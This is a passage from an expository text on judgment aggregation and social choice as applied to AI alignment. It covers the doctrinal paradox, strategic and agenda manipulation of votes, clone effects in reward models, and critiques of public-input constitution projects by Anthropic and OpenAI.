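$$0.7^3+3\times 0.7^2\times 0.3=0.784$$

If both premises are true, the premise-based procedure reaches the right conclusion only if a majority is right about each one, which has a probability of 0.784², or 61%. Under the conclusion-based procedure, each reviewer votes "safe" only if she is right about both premises, which has a probability of 0.7², or 49%. The chance that at least two of the three vote "safe" is also about 49%.

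If a premise is false, people can reach the right conclusion by mistake. For example, two medicines may be unsafe together because they thin the blood. A reviewer who wrongly thinks they don't will still vote "unsafe" if she also wrongly thinks that one slows the breakdown of the other.

| Which premises are true | Premise-based procedure is right | Conclusion-based procedure is right |
|---|---|---|
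| Both | 61% | 49% |
| One | 83% | 89% |
| Neither | 95% | 98% |

The better procedure therefore depends on how often the premises are true. If each premise is true half the time, independently of the other, both procedures are about 81% reliable. If each is true 70% of the time, the premise-based procedure is 74% reliable and the conclusion-based procedure is 70% reliable. If each is true 30% of the time, the figures are 87% and 89%.

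*Democratic answers to complex questions* (Bovens and Rabinowicz, 2006) compared the two procedures under these assumptions and found that the premise-based one is usually more reliable. The conclusion-based procedure does best when the group is small, the voters are not very competent and the premises are seldom true.

With 101 reviewers and two true premises, the premise-based procedure is almost certain to be right, but the conclusion-based procedure is right only 42% of the time. Its accuracy falls to 26% with 1,001 reviewers and 2% with 10,001, because each reviewer has slightly less than an even chance of voting "safe", so a larger group is more likely to reject a true conclusion.

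Voters avoid this problem if their competence on each premise exceeds √0.5, or about 0.71, because each voter is then more likely than not to be right about both. Above that level, both procedures become almost perfectly reliable as the group grows. With *k* premises the threshold is the *k*-th root of 0.5, which is 0.79 for three premises, 0.84 for four and 0.93 for ten. A vote on the conclusion can therefore fail when there are many premises, even if the voters are good at judging each one.

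These results depend on the assumption that a person's errors on different premises are independent. Errors can also be fully correlated. For example, a reviewer who misreads the names of the medicines might get both premises wrong, while one who reads them correctly gets both right. With three such reviewers, the two procedures give the same result and are right 78% of the time when both premises are true.

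### Being right for the right reasons

The conclusion-based procedure is sometimes right because errors cancel out. When exactly one premise is true, it reaches the right conclusion 89% of the time, but a majority of reviewers judge both premises correctly only 49% of the time. The premise-based procedure reaches the right conclusion less often (83%), but it gets both premises right 61% of the time.

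In *Democracy and Argument*, a shorter version of their paper, Bovens and Rabinowicz prove that the premise-based procedure always has this advantage. If a majority of voters are right about both premises, a majority must be right about each. But a majority can be right about each premise without a majority being right about both, because the two majorities may be made up of different voters.

Reasons matter when someone will use them again. If the reviewers conclude that two medicines are unsafe together because both thin the blood, the AI may suggest a replacement that doesn't thin the blood. This could be dangerous if the real problem is that one medicine slows the breakdown of the other. Publishing the reasons also lets people challenge them, which Pettit considers important in a democracy. A patient who knows why the AI refused can point to a trial that contradicts one of the reasons.

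For a single decision that no later decision will rely on, being right as often as possible may be enough. Bovens and Rabinowicz also note that some philosophers define knowledge as true belief reached by a reliable method. On that view, the conclusion-based procedure can sometimes be the better source of knowledge, even though some of its voters reason badly.

### When the conclusion is easier to judge

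So far we have assumed that people judge each premise better than the conclusion. List points out that they can also judge the conclusion better, and gives the example of a space agency's board deciding whether a shuttle is safe. The shuttle is safe if and only if every component works. An experienced engineer may be able to tell that something is wrong without knowing which part is faulty.

The same could happen with medicines. Suppose two medicines could interact dangerously in three ways, and they do interact in one of them. Each of 101 pharmacologists has a 60% chance of thinking there is a danger, made up of a 30% chance of naming the right interaction and a 15% chance of naming each of the other two. If they vote on whether the medicines are safe together, the majority will correctly say no about 98% of the time. If they vote on each interaction separately, a majority will almost always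 reject each one, and the group will declare the medicines safe.

A developer should therefore ask people about whatever they can judge best. Annotators may recognise a bad medical answer without being able to find the error, or they may be able to check each factual claim without knowing what the claims imply together.

The developer should also consider which kind of mistake would be worse. When a conclusion requires every premise to be true, the premise-based procedure accepts it whenever the conclusion-based one does, and sometimes when it doesn't. It therefore wrongly declares medicines safe more often and wrongly declares them unsafe less often. If a dangerous answer is much worse than an unnecessary refusal, this favours a vote on the conclusion. But she could instead require a larger majority for each premise, which would make the AI more cautious while still providing reasons for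 its decisions.

*Collective Intelligence through Aggregation* (2026) is the paper by List and Dietrich that contains their work on the median. According to LMU, it also finds that groups facing connected questions often cannot have consistency, accuracy and protection against manipulation all at once. One remedy it discusses is to combine people's judgments on key questions first and infer the remaining answers. This generalises the premise-based procedure, and it requires somebody to decide which questions are key.

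### Voters who look ahead

A judge who cares mainly about the verdict has a reason to misreport her views under the premise-based procedure. Judge 2 thinks that the defendant broke his promise but that there was no valid contract, so she wants him found not liable. He loses if she votes honestly, but if she falsely denies the breach, only Judge 1 affirms it and the defendant wins. Judge 3 can get the same result by falsely denying the contract.

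If both of them lie, the court will reject both premises, although a majority believe each one. The verdict will be the same as in an honest vote on liability, but the court's published reasons will be false. In *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2007) prove a general version of this result for *outcome-oriented* voters, who care first about the conclusion. Such a voter does best to accept every premise if she accepts the conclusion and reject every premise if she does not. When all voters do this, the premise-based procedure reaches the same conclusion as an honest vote on the conclusion.

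*Reason-oriented* voters care first about getting the premises right, so they vote honestly under the premise-based procedure. Many people probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose Judge 2 just wants as many of the court's three findings as possible to match her own. She gains nothing by lying about the breach, because the verdict would then match hers but the finding on the breach no longer would.

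Under the conclusion-based procedure, voters who care only about the outcome cannot gain by misreporting their views. A developer loses this advantage if she also wants to know people's reasons. An annotator who opposes medical chatbots on principle could mark their answers as inaccurate even if she believes they are accurate. Barron and colleagues found that moral questions can change people's factual answers even when nobody intends to deceive.

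The difficulty of working out how to manipulate a vote may offer some protection against manipulation. Endriss, Grandi and Porello (2012), in *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation*, prove that deciding whether a judge can successfully manipulate the premise-based procedure is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. But this result concerns the hardest cases. Judge 2 can work out what to do in a few seconds, and an AI agent voting alongside other agents could probably do the same in much larger cases. Endriss and colleagues warn against relying on such results for protection in practice.

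People may also vote strategically when they all want the same thing. De Clippel and Eliaz (2013), in *Premise-Based versus Outcome-Based Information Aggregation*, study groups whose members agree about which facts would justify a decision but have different evidence about those facts. A member's vote changes the result only when the others are evenly split, and such a split also gives that member evidence about the facts.

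Each of the 101 reviewers is right about each premise with probability 0.7. When they vote honestly on the conclusion, about 49% say "safe" if both premises are true, 21% if only one is true and 9% if neither is. A reviewer's vote changes the result only if the other 100 are tied, and a tie suggests that both premises are true. A reviewer who doubts one premise should therefore realise that, if her vote matters, the medicines are probably safe.

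If every reviewer with a single doubt reasoned like this, the group would approve too many dangerous combinations. If each of them instead votes "safe" a quarter of the time, the expected share of "safe" votes is about 60% when both premises are true, 36% when one is and 20% when neither is. The majority then approves a safe combination 97% of the time, up from 42%, and almost never approves a dangerous one.

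De Clippel and Eliaz prove that large groups voting on the conclusion can almost always become nearly perfect in this way, so voting on the premises adds little. In groups of any size, voting on the premises is at least as good as voting on the conclusion if members choose their strategies well, because they can imitate a vote on the conclusion by agreeing on one set of answers that means yes and another that means no. The gain can be worthwhile in a small group. In an example with three voters and three premises, the best possible vote on the conclusion is wrong about 17% of the time, while an honest vote on the premises is wrong 12.5% of the time.

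Ordinary annotators are unlikely to vote "safe" a quarter of the time when in doubt, but a developer can get the same benefit by changing the threshold. If 101 reviewers vote honestly on the conclusion and she approves any combination that at least 35% of them call safe, she will be right more than 99% of the time. But she has to know how competent the reviewers are to choose that threshold, because at a competence of 0.6, even a safe combination would get only 36% of the votes on average.

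Asking users which procedure they prefer may not help a developer much, because they could give the opposite answer for another example. In experiments published in 2007 and 2010, the psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon found that people's preferred procedure for resolving the doctrinal paradox varied with the kind of decision and with how he framed it.

### When a premise is a value

The calculations about reliability apply only where there is a right answer. Bovens and Rabinowicz acknowledge that in some contexts the right decision may be whatever a legitimate procedure produces. They add that people who lose a vote often think the decision was wrong, and not only because it was bad for them. These voters may argue that it conflicts with the group's own goals. If the members share a goal, a vote on how to reach it can be mistaken. But Ana and Carla weigh the harm to patients differently,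 so a competence figure of 0.7 doesn't apply to their answers to the value premise.

Another argument for the premise-based procedure does not require values to be true or false. If everyone learned that the factual premise is false, meaning that fewer than 6 in 10 of the AI's answers are safe, everyone would want a refusal under the developer's rule. If they learned that it is true, each person would want an answer exactly when she accepts the value premise. An informed majority would therefore want the AI to answer if and only if the factual premise is true and a majority accepts the value premise. The premise-based procedure gives this result whenever the group is right about the fact.

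Voting on the conclusion often gives the wrong result. Suppose the answers are safe enough, 60% of a large group accept the value premise, and each person has a 70% chance of being right about the fact, whatever their values. Only 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%, will vote for the AI to answer. The group will choose a refusal, although 60% would want an answer if they knew the facts. A vote on the conclusion would give the right result only if each person had a better than 83% chance of being right about the fact.

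Ben's vote shows what goes wrong. He accepts the value premise, and he votes for a refusal only because he underestimates the AI. A vote on the conclusion adds his factual mistake to Carla's concern about harm, and together they outnumber Ana. Under the premise-based procedure, Ana and Carla outvote Ben about the fact, and Ana and Ben outvote Carla about the value. Carla may still dislike the result, but she has lost only on a question where most of the group disagrees with her. (If Ben is right about the fact, of course, the premise-based procedure makes the AI give answers that all three would oppose.)

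This argument does not apply to a rule with two value premises. Suppose a chatbot should give its opinion of a politician if and only if users are entitled to a frank reply and such a reply would be fair to the politician's opponents. Three people could split on these premises as the judges did. Two of them would oppose giving the opinion, and the premise-based procedure would overrule this majority even though neither person was making a factual mistake that new evidence could correct.

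Voting on the reasons can also produce a conclusion that every member rejects. List describes three legislators who all want to protect a natural habitat, one for scientific reasons, one for religious reasons and one for economic reasons. Any one of these reasons would be enough, but two of the three legislators reject each one. If they vote on the reasons, all three fail and the habitat loses its protection.

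The legislators' agreement is different from the duellists' spurious unanimity. The duellists held beliefs that could not both be true, whereas a habitat can be valuable to scientists, worshippers and businesses at the same time. On what List calls the *minimal liberal* account, a group should decide only what to do and leave the reasons private. The case for this account is strong here, because the legislators would gain little by settling why the habitat matters. An official statement that they were protecting God's creation might even drive away an atheist who had been happy to support them.

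The opposing view, which List calls the *comprehensive deliberative* account, holds that a group should justify its decisions with reasons it has also decided together, and all these judgments should be consistent. For a single choice between values, the argument for consistency seems weaker than the argument for giving people what they want. The argument for consistency becomes stronger when one group must set policy for thousands of similar cases. People cannot vote on every conclusion in advance, so they have to agree on some general premises and let somebody else apply them.

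### Where AI training methods fit

Pairwise ratings are votes on conclusions, since they don't record the annotators' reasons. In the large group described above, only 42% would choose the answer over the refusal. A reward model that fit their choices would score the refusal higher, even though most of the group would want the answer if they knew how reliable it was. Annotators may also apply their own criteria, such as whether a response sounds friendly, and the developer can't exclude those criteria from a vote on the conclusion.

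She could instead ask them separate questions, such as whether the response is accurate and whether an accurate response would be worth the risk. This is closer to the premise-based procedure, but she would have to decide how to combine the answers. The judges had a law defining when a defendant is liable, but annotators may disagree about whether accuracy is essential or just one consideration among several. List notes that groups can disagree about such connections as well as about the premises.

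The Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024, collects reasons before members vote. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several statements that might express the group's shared view, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The members then rank the most promising drafts themselves. They criticise the winner, and the system uses their comments to write new drafts, which the members then rank.

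The members' reasons influence the statements, but the final vote is on finished statements. This protects the group from the doctrinal paradox as long as each draft is consistent. However, a person who ranks a draft first may accept its recommendation and reject one of its reasons, or the reverse. A group could therefore endorse a statement containing a factual claim that most of its members think is false. Members can object during the round of criticism, but the ranking does not record whether they still object when they vote.

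In the experiments, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. This is good evidence that the system can write statements people like, but not that their factual claims were more accurate, since people can also like a statement that repeats a mistake they share.

Written constitutions are closer to votes on premises, at least when the people they affect have a say in them. For example, a principle against dangerous medical advice is a value premise, and the model supplies the factual premise, which is whether particular advice is dangerous, when it applies the principle. Nobody has to vote on each response, so a constitution can cover questions that nobody foresaw. People's mistakes about pharmacology also have less influence, and the model's mistakes have more, because the model assesses the medicines.

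However, a constitution rarely works like the law in the contract case, where the premises settle the conclusion. One principle may require the model to be helpful and another to avoid harm, without specifying how much risk is acceptable for how much help. Ana and Carla could both vote for these principles and still disagree about nearly every difficult medical question. The model then has to make the trade-off without instruction from either of them. To get that instruction, the developer would have to ask about the trade-off directly, as she did with the question about answers that are safe 6 times in 10.

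The level of detail in the premises can also change the result. Bovens and Rabinowicz show that a group may accept a broad premise while rejecting every specific claim that would make it true. Suppose one person thinks a companion chatbot harms its users' sleep, another thinks it harms their friendships, and a third thinks it does neither. If they vote on whether it harms sleep or friendships, they say yes by two to one. If they vote on each harm separately, they reject both claims by two to one, so a model that may restrict the chatbot only if it causes one of these harms will not restrict it.

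## Can whoever chooses the questions decide the answer?

In the companion chatbot example, a group accepted a broad claim and rejected both narrower claims that could make it true. Anyone who can predict how a group will vote can exploit such patterns by choosing the questions. Dietrich (2016), in *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, illustrates this with a central bank whose three board members vote on claims about the economy. The chair knows that most of them don't expect prices to rise, but he wants the board to conclude that prices will rise. So he replaces "prices will rise" on the *agenda*, the set of propositions or options put to the group, with "the economy will grow" and "if the economy grows, prices will rise".

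| | Will the economy grow? | If it grows, will prices rise? | Will prices rise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Member 2 | no | yes | no |
| Member 3 | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Both new propositions pass by two votes to one. Together they imply that prices will rise, although two of the three members think they won't. (Dietrich counts the conditional as false only if the economy grows and prices don't rise. Member 2 expects no growth, so he accepts it.)

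Nobody lies in this example, and the chair may be right. Dietrich leaves open whether the chair sincerely expects inflation or just wants the bank to raise interest rates. Voting on reasons is also often more accurate than voting on conclusions. But the chair picked these questions because he knew what result they would produce, and would have picked others if those had suited him better.

Votes on preferences can give a chair the same power. Suppose three people rank an AI's possible responses ABC, BCA and CAB, as in Condorcet's cycle. A majority then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The chair has them vote on two responses first, and the winner then faces the third. If he starts with B against C, B wins and then loses to A. He can get any result he wants by keeping his favourite for last, because it will always beat the winner of the first vote.

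### Why a better voting rule does not solve the problem

A chair cannot reverse a group's answer to a question by adding or removing other questions if the answer depends only on what members think about that question. This condition is called *independence*. Let *Jᵢ* be the set of propositions that member *i* accepts, and let *F* be the rule that turns everyone's judgments into the group's. Independence requires, for every proposition *p* on the agenda,

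$$\big(p\in J_i \Leftrightarrow p\in J'_i\ \text{ for every } i\big)\ \Longrightarrow\ \big(p\in F(J_1,\dots,J_n)\Leftrightarrow p\in F(J'_1,\dots,J'_n)\big)$$

If the same people accept *p* in two situations, the group must accept it in both or reject it in both, whatever its members think about everything else.

Majority voting meets this condition, but it can produce contradictions, as it did for the judges in the contract case. List and Pettit showed in 2002 that the same is true of any other rule that meets the condition and treats all members alike and all propositions alike. Later theorems did not require equal treatment. The best known, from work by Dietrich and List (2007) and by Elad Dokow and Ron Holzman (2010), resembles Arrow's theorem. It concerns rules that accept any combination of consistent individual judgments and always answer every question without contradiction. If such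 a rule satisfies independence and adopts the members' view whenever they agree about everything, then on some agendas it must be a dictatorship, always copying the same member.

The theorem applies to *strongly connected* agendas, which meet two conditions. First, a chain of inferences leads from any proposition to any other, where each step may use further propositions on the agenda. Second, the agenda includes a contradictory set of propositions. Removing any one of them makes the set consistent, and so does replacing some pair of them with their opposites.

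A ranking of three or more options meets both conditions if we treat each comparison as a proposition. Given "B is better than C", "A is better than B" implies "A is better than C", and similar steps connect all the other comparisons. The contradictory set is the cycle in which A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. Reversing the first two comparisons leaves a consistent ranking, with C first, B second and A third. Arrow's theorem therefore follows as a special case, since one of his five conditions is independence applied to comparisons between options.

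The bank's three questions are not strongly connected, so this theorem doesn't apply to them. The board could, for example, accept that the economy will grow only if every member expects it, and accept either of the other propositions if at least one member does. This rule satisfies independence, never produces a contradiction and has no dictator. But with the votes in the table, the board would conclude that prices will rise without growth. Every member rejects that conclusion, since Member 1 expects growth and the other two expect prices not to rise.

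Dietrich therefore adds a condition called *implicit consensus preservation*. If every member's judgments imply a proposition, the group's judgments must imply it too, even if nobody voted on it. He proves that when a group has at least three members and its agenda is neither nested nor tiny, only a dictatorship satisfies both this condition and independence. A *tiny* agenda has at most two questions. A *nested* agenda has propositions that can be ordered so that each implies the next, such as "prices will rise by at most 1%", "by at most 2%" and "by at most 3%". Majority voting works on a nested agenda because the result always matches the median member's view.

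The theorem even covers questions with no logical connection. Suppose three people predict whether tomorrow will be sunny, warm and windy, and each expects only two of the three, with no two people choosing the same pair. A majority expects each kind of weather, so the group predicts all three together, even though every member thinks that won't happen.

However, implicit consensus preservation is a demanding condition. Dietrich shows that it amounts to requiring the group always to adopt the complete judgments of one of its members, though not always the same one. Suppose three people rank four options ABCD, CBDA and DBAC. Everyone ranks B second, so the condition requires the group to do so too, whereas the Borda rule puts B first. If they are ranking medicines by how well they work, they all believe that B is not the best, and a group that put it first would contradict that shared belief.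 But if they are ranking the medicines by which they would most like to take, B may be an excellent compromise. So the condition is more convincing for beliefs than for preferences.

Dietrich also distinguishes three kinds of protection against an agenda setter, which he calls basic, full and focal *agenda-insensitivity*.

| Protection | What the agenda setter cannot reverse | When it requires a dictator |
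|---|---|---|
| Basic | The answer to a question that is on both agendas | On strongly connected agendas |
| Full | Any answer that both agendas settle, directly or by implication | On any agenda with more than one question, unless the answers are fixed in advance |
| Focal | Any such answer that every member supports | Not on its own, but with basic protection, on every agenda that is neither nested nor tiny |

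(The results for basic protection assume that the group follows its members when they agree about everything.)

Basic protection would stop the bank's chair if the board could also have been asked all three questions at once. The board's answers to the full list would then have to match its answers to both shorter lists, which is impossible because the answers to the shorter lists contradict each other. Almost no group can have full protection. A group can have focal protection without a dictator, for example by adopting the judgments of whichever member is most typical, but the chair can still reverse the group's judgment on anything members disagree about.

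Making the questions vaguer does not reliably prevent dictatorship. Nagai and Ono (2026) show in *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* that it can arise even when every question is about what must or may be true. Their agendas repeat such qualifiers in front of a single claim, so few surveys would look like them.

### What changes when people give numbers

The theorems concern yes-or-no judgments and rankings. A group that collects probabilities has more room. Suppose the bank's board members give these probabilities, which fit the way they voted:

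| | Growth, prices rise | Growth, prices don't rise | No growth, prices don't rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Member 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Member 3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

If the chair asks directly about rising prices, the members say 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, which average one third. If he asks about growth and the conditional instead, each averages two thirds. At least one of the two is always true, so the probability that both are true is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1, or one third. The chair can no longer change the answer by choosing which of these questions to ask.

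Linear pooling, which averages people's probabilities, satisfies independence without a dictator or contradictions, so the choice of questions can't change its answer. This protection is lost if the board rounds each average to a yes or no, because it would then contradict itself by accepting growth and the conditional but denying that prices will rise. Geometric pooling lacks the protection even before rounding. In an earlier example, the pooled probability that an answer was safe rose from 0.5 to 0.56 when the developer listed two kinds of drug interaction separately.

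Adding up utilities on a fixed scale protects values in a similar way, because a new option does not change the total for an old one. But if the developer rescales each person's utilities from 0 to 1 across the available options, an agenda setter can make one person's preferences among the existing options count for less by adding an option she detests. Rescaling then moves her utilities for the existing options closer together. A developer who wants protection must therefore justify one scale for everyone and keep it when the options change.

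### The answers on offer are an agenda too

People who rate a chatbot's responses compare options that the developer has chosen or generated, and seldom vote on propositions. Those options are the agenda. An ideal reward model ranks them by the Borda rule, which violates independence because a response's score depends on the other responses it is compared with. According to Conitzer and colleagues, the general lesson of Arrow's theorem is that a group can avoid a dictatorship only by letting other options affect how it ranks any two.

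Suppose raters compare two answers to the medical question. Answer I tells the user about the interaction, and answer C cautions her and suggests asking a pharmacist. If 52% prefer I and 48% prefer C, I wins. The developer then adds C′, a slightly clumsier paraphrase of C that everyone ranks just below C. Each answer's score is the average number of rivals that raters rank below it.

| | Points without C′ | Points with C′ |
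|---|---|---|
| I | 0.52 | 1.04 |
| C | 0.48 | 1.48 |
| C′ | not offered | 0.48 |

Now C wins, although nobody has changed their mind about I or C. Everyone prefers C to its paraphrase, so adding the paraphrase earns C a full point, while I gains only 0.52.

If a share *s* of raters prefer I and the developer adds *k* such paraphrases, I scores *s*(1 + *k*) and C scores 1 − *s* + *k*. C therefore wins whenever

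$$s<\frac{k+1}{k+2}$$

One paraphrase can overturn any majority smaller than two thirds, and nine can overturn a majority of 90%.

Adding near-duplicates of an option, which voting theorists call *clones*, can also hurt that option's chances. Conitzer and colleagues describe a group choosing between a Chinese and an Indian restaurant, in which 52% prefer the Chinese one. Someone then lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options. If everyone votes only for their first choice, each floor gets 26% and the Indian restaurant wins with 48%.

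The same can happen under the Borda rule if the copies are equally good. In the earlier example with 100 raters, 55 preferred the full answer to the warning, but the warning won with an average win rate of 0.725, against 0.55 for the full answer. Suppose the developer adds eight equally good versions of the warning, so that raters split evenly between any two. Each warning's average win rate falls to 0.545, and the full answer wins because its rate is still 0.55. A developer could promote an answer by adding slightly worse versions of it, or defeat it by adding equally good ones.

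The choice of questions can also decide the answer by accident. Halpern and colleagues point out that a language model often produces a few basic answers in many wordings, so a reward model may partly reflect which answer the language model repeated most.

### Giving less weight to duplicates

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) propose a fix in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*. They call a training method *robust to approximate clones* if it gives near-duplicate responses almost the same score, and if adding a response close enough to an existing one changes the existing scores by as little as we like. They prove that the standard way of fitting a reward model lacks this property.

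Their alternative represents each response as a point in a space where similar responses are close together. A response's weight is the share of the space closer to it than to any other response in the data. In their example, the space is a square with sides of length 1 and responses at three corners.

| Response | Weight before adding the clone | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
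| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1), the clone | none | 0.395 |

The clone takes most of its weight from the response it resembles, and the other two lose little. Training then multiplies each comparison's importance by the weights of its two responses. They also prove that the fitted scores rank responses by a weighted average win rate, so beating ten versions of one answer counts for about as much as beating it once.

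This fixes the example with nine warnings. If the warnings share a third of the total weight, the warning beats the full answer again. But it may not protect answer I from the effect of the clumsy paraphrase. Suppose I has half the weight, and C and C′ have a quarter each. If each answer counts as tied with itself, the weighted win rate is 0.51 for I and 0.615 for C, so C still wins. The theorem assumes that raters are split almost evenly between two nearly identical responses, but here they all prefer C to C′.

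Rules based on head-to-head majorities would keep I, which beats both versions of C. One such rule, the *maximal lottery*, picks a response at random, using a mixture of probabilities that raters on average like at least as much as any other. If a single response beats every other, the lottery always picks it. Exact copies cannot affect the result, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies sometimes can, however small the difference.

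To test their method, Procaccia and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write descriptions of Paris and play raters who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard method, descriptions of romance received the highest average score at first, but descriptions of art did after the researchers added clones. With the weights, adding clones barely changed the scores. The experiment shows that clones can change which answer a reward model favours, but the raters were simulated, and the researchers warn that real answers would probably not fall so neatly into three topics. They did not study how often clones affect real training data.

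The repair also depends on how the developer measures similarity. She has to choose a method for turning text into points, a measure of distance and the space of all possible responses. Procaccia and colleagues got similar results with several choices of space, but no measure suits every purpose. "These medicines are safe together" and "these medicines are unsafe together" give opposite advice even though they differ by only two letters, and a short warning may give the same advice as a long one. As Halpern and colleagues put it, the developer must specify when responses count as close instead of having to find duplicates. Someone who wanted to promote answer C could then word its paraphrases so that the measure placed them far apart.

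### Who chose the questions for the public?

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, to train a model on principles from the public. The two organisations recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, but only from people who had recently read about and discussed generative AI. Pilots without this filter had attracted more spam. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements about how an AI should behave. After 30 votes, they could propose statements for others to vote on.

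The participants had a real say over the agenda, but the researchers shaped it at every stage. They began with 21 "seed" statements, seven of which came directly from principles in Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants submitted 1,127 statements, and moderation left 275 in total. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and offensive statements, along with any they considered irrelevant. They excluded "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the model had no means of reporting anything. This was a factual reason for removing a question about values, and it would not apply to a later model that can send email.

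To select among the remaining statements, an algorithm divided participants into two groups by how they voted. Each statement *s* then received a score for *group-aware consensus*:

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g}P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$$

This formula multiplies together the estimated share of each group *g* that agrees with the statement. That makes it stricter than majority rule, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process a kind of rule by the majority. The groups had 708 and 386 members. If 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one agreed with a statement, it would have 79% support overall but score only 0.475, below the lowest score included in the constitution, 0.723. A minority too small or scattered to form its own group doesn't get this protection, however strongly it objects.

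The researchers set that cut-off by counting the ideas in Anthropic's constitution. They found 95 and took the highest-scoring public statements until they had the same number. They did this because they wanted the two constitutions to be comparable and were cautious about a training method built for the original. These are sensible reasons, but the length of the company's document still determined which public proposals were included.

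They then merged similar statements by hand, so that an idea would not gain influence just because many people had submitted it. This addressed the clone problem, but merging can create principles that nobody voted on. For example, they combined statements about encouraging the common good, inspiring peaceful dialogue and helping communities flourish. If 90% of people agree with each of three statements, as few as 70% may agree with all three. Finally, they reworded everything as instructions for comparing responses. "AI should never control humans" became part of an instruction to choose the response "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans". This replaced a prohibition with an instruction that only selects the better of two responses.

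Huang and colleagues think the seeds are unlikely to have influenced the result, because they were a small part of the 275 statements and mainly the first voters would have seen more of them. Nine of the 21 seeds reappear in the final constitution, alone or merged with other statements, including five of the seven that came from Anthropic's principles. That could be influence, but few people would vote against telling an AI not to endorse torture, whoever suggested it. The other twelve seeds were left out of the constitution, so participants did not simply approve what the researchers gave them. Measuring how much the seeds mattered would require a second group with different seeds.

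The seed statements certainly affected which conflicts came to light. Huang and colleagues give two examples of conflicting public statements that failed to win over both groups, and both were seeds. One puts the common good above individual rights, and the other puts individual liberty above collective welfare.

The choice of principles matters for the medical question. Anthropic's constitution included a principle that the model should choose responses that do not offer medical advice. The researchers put a similar statement to the public, that the AI should not act as if it were giving official professional advice. The statement might have reached the final list with a lower cut-off, but it did not, and the public constitution has no such principle.

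OpenAI kept more control over the agenda in a 2025 survey about its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts (OpenAI, *Collective alignment*, 2025). OpenAI selected the prompts and generated four responses to each, three of them meant to cover different opinions about the best reply. Participants ranked the responses, explained their rankings and rated criteria that OpenAI had written. They could also write their own criteria, but OpenAI later explained that it did not show these to other participants. Only the author of each criterion rated it, whereas in the Anthropic project one person's idea could win support from everyone else.

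OpenAI reports that participants agreed with its Model Spec about 80% of the time. It calculated this by having one of its own models rank the same responses according to that model's reading of the Spec. The figure therefore measures agreement with the model's interpretation, on prompts that OpenAI chose. Disagreement was concentrated in areas such as politics, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories. If agreement were 60% on such topics and 85% on the rest, the overall figure would be 80% if a fifth of the prompts concerned these topics and 70% if three fifths did, even though nobody had changed their opinion. OpenAI acknowledges that its choice of prompts "shaped the feedback".

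OpenAI also decided what to do with the results. Researchers and an AI model turned disagreements into proposed changes, and after an internal review OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It was cautious partly because participants judged single conversations and could not see whether a more permissive rule would enable mass manipulation. OpenAI may well know more than participants about such risks. But participants whose views were rejected could not tell whether OpenAI had corrected a factual mistake or overruled a value, and OpenAI did not check its final proposals with them. More recently, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes continuing investment in this kind of public feedback.

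In both exercises, the company's choices could have changed the result, but neither account gives evidence that the company made them for that purpose. Both companies described their methods and released data, which someone trying to rig a result would have less reason to do. Dietrich's theorems likewise concern opportunities to manipulate, and he does not model whether an agenda setter uses them. The case for safeguards is that an agenda can distort a result even when its author means well, and that the temptation to manipulate it grows as more depends on the result.

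### What would limit the agenda setter's power?

Letting participants propose questions makes it harder for an organiser to leave out an inconvenient one. If any board member could put "prices will rise" back on the agenda, the chair's plan would at least produce an open contradiction. But a determined group could flood an open agenda with near-duplicates, so someone still has to moderate it. In the Anthropic project, moderation removed about three quarters of the statements. An organiser can make moderation easier to check by publishing each rejected statement with the reason.

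Another safeguard is to let someone with less at stake set the agenda. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. This would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, although whoever organised the assembly would still choose its first questions and the experts who brief it.

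Organisers can also measure how much the agenda matters by randomly giving participants different sets of questions. Half could vote on whether a chatbot should answer medical questions, while the others vote on how reliable it is and how much reliability they would require. Fuchs and colleagues similarly varied the order of their questions to economists and found that it affected support for welfare payments. To detect a difference between 50% and 60% support, an organiser would need about 390 people in each half, so a survey of 1,000 is large enough. Random assignment measures only the effects of the agendas included, so an organiser who writes every version can still leave out a question that would embarrass her.

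An easier check is to put the same problem to people in two equivalent forms. Dietrich calls two agendas *equivalent* if complete answers to one settle the same propositions as complete answers to the other. The bank's chair could ask whether the economy will grow and whether prices will rise, or he could ask about each of the four possible combinations.

On the first agenda, majority voting produces a forecast of growth without rising prices. On the second, a majority rejects each of the four combinations, including this one, which only Member 3 expects. The board would do better to report the average of its members' probabilities, which gives three of the combinations equal probability.

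## Could an AI take its facts from one source and its values from another?

An organiser can choose who answers each question as well as which questions to ask. For example, forecasters might estimate how reliable a chatbot's medical answers are, while the public decides how much risk is acceptable. Several proposals for governing countries or AI systems divide the work this way. Each needs somebody to decide which questions are factual.

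### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

The economist Robin Hanson invented a form of government called *futarchy*, in which people would "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". As Hanson explains in *Futarchy*, elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, which might combine wealth with health, leisure and equality. Speculators would then bet on how each proposed policy would affect that measure. A policy would become law when market prices clearly indicated that it would raise welfare.

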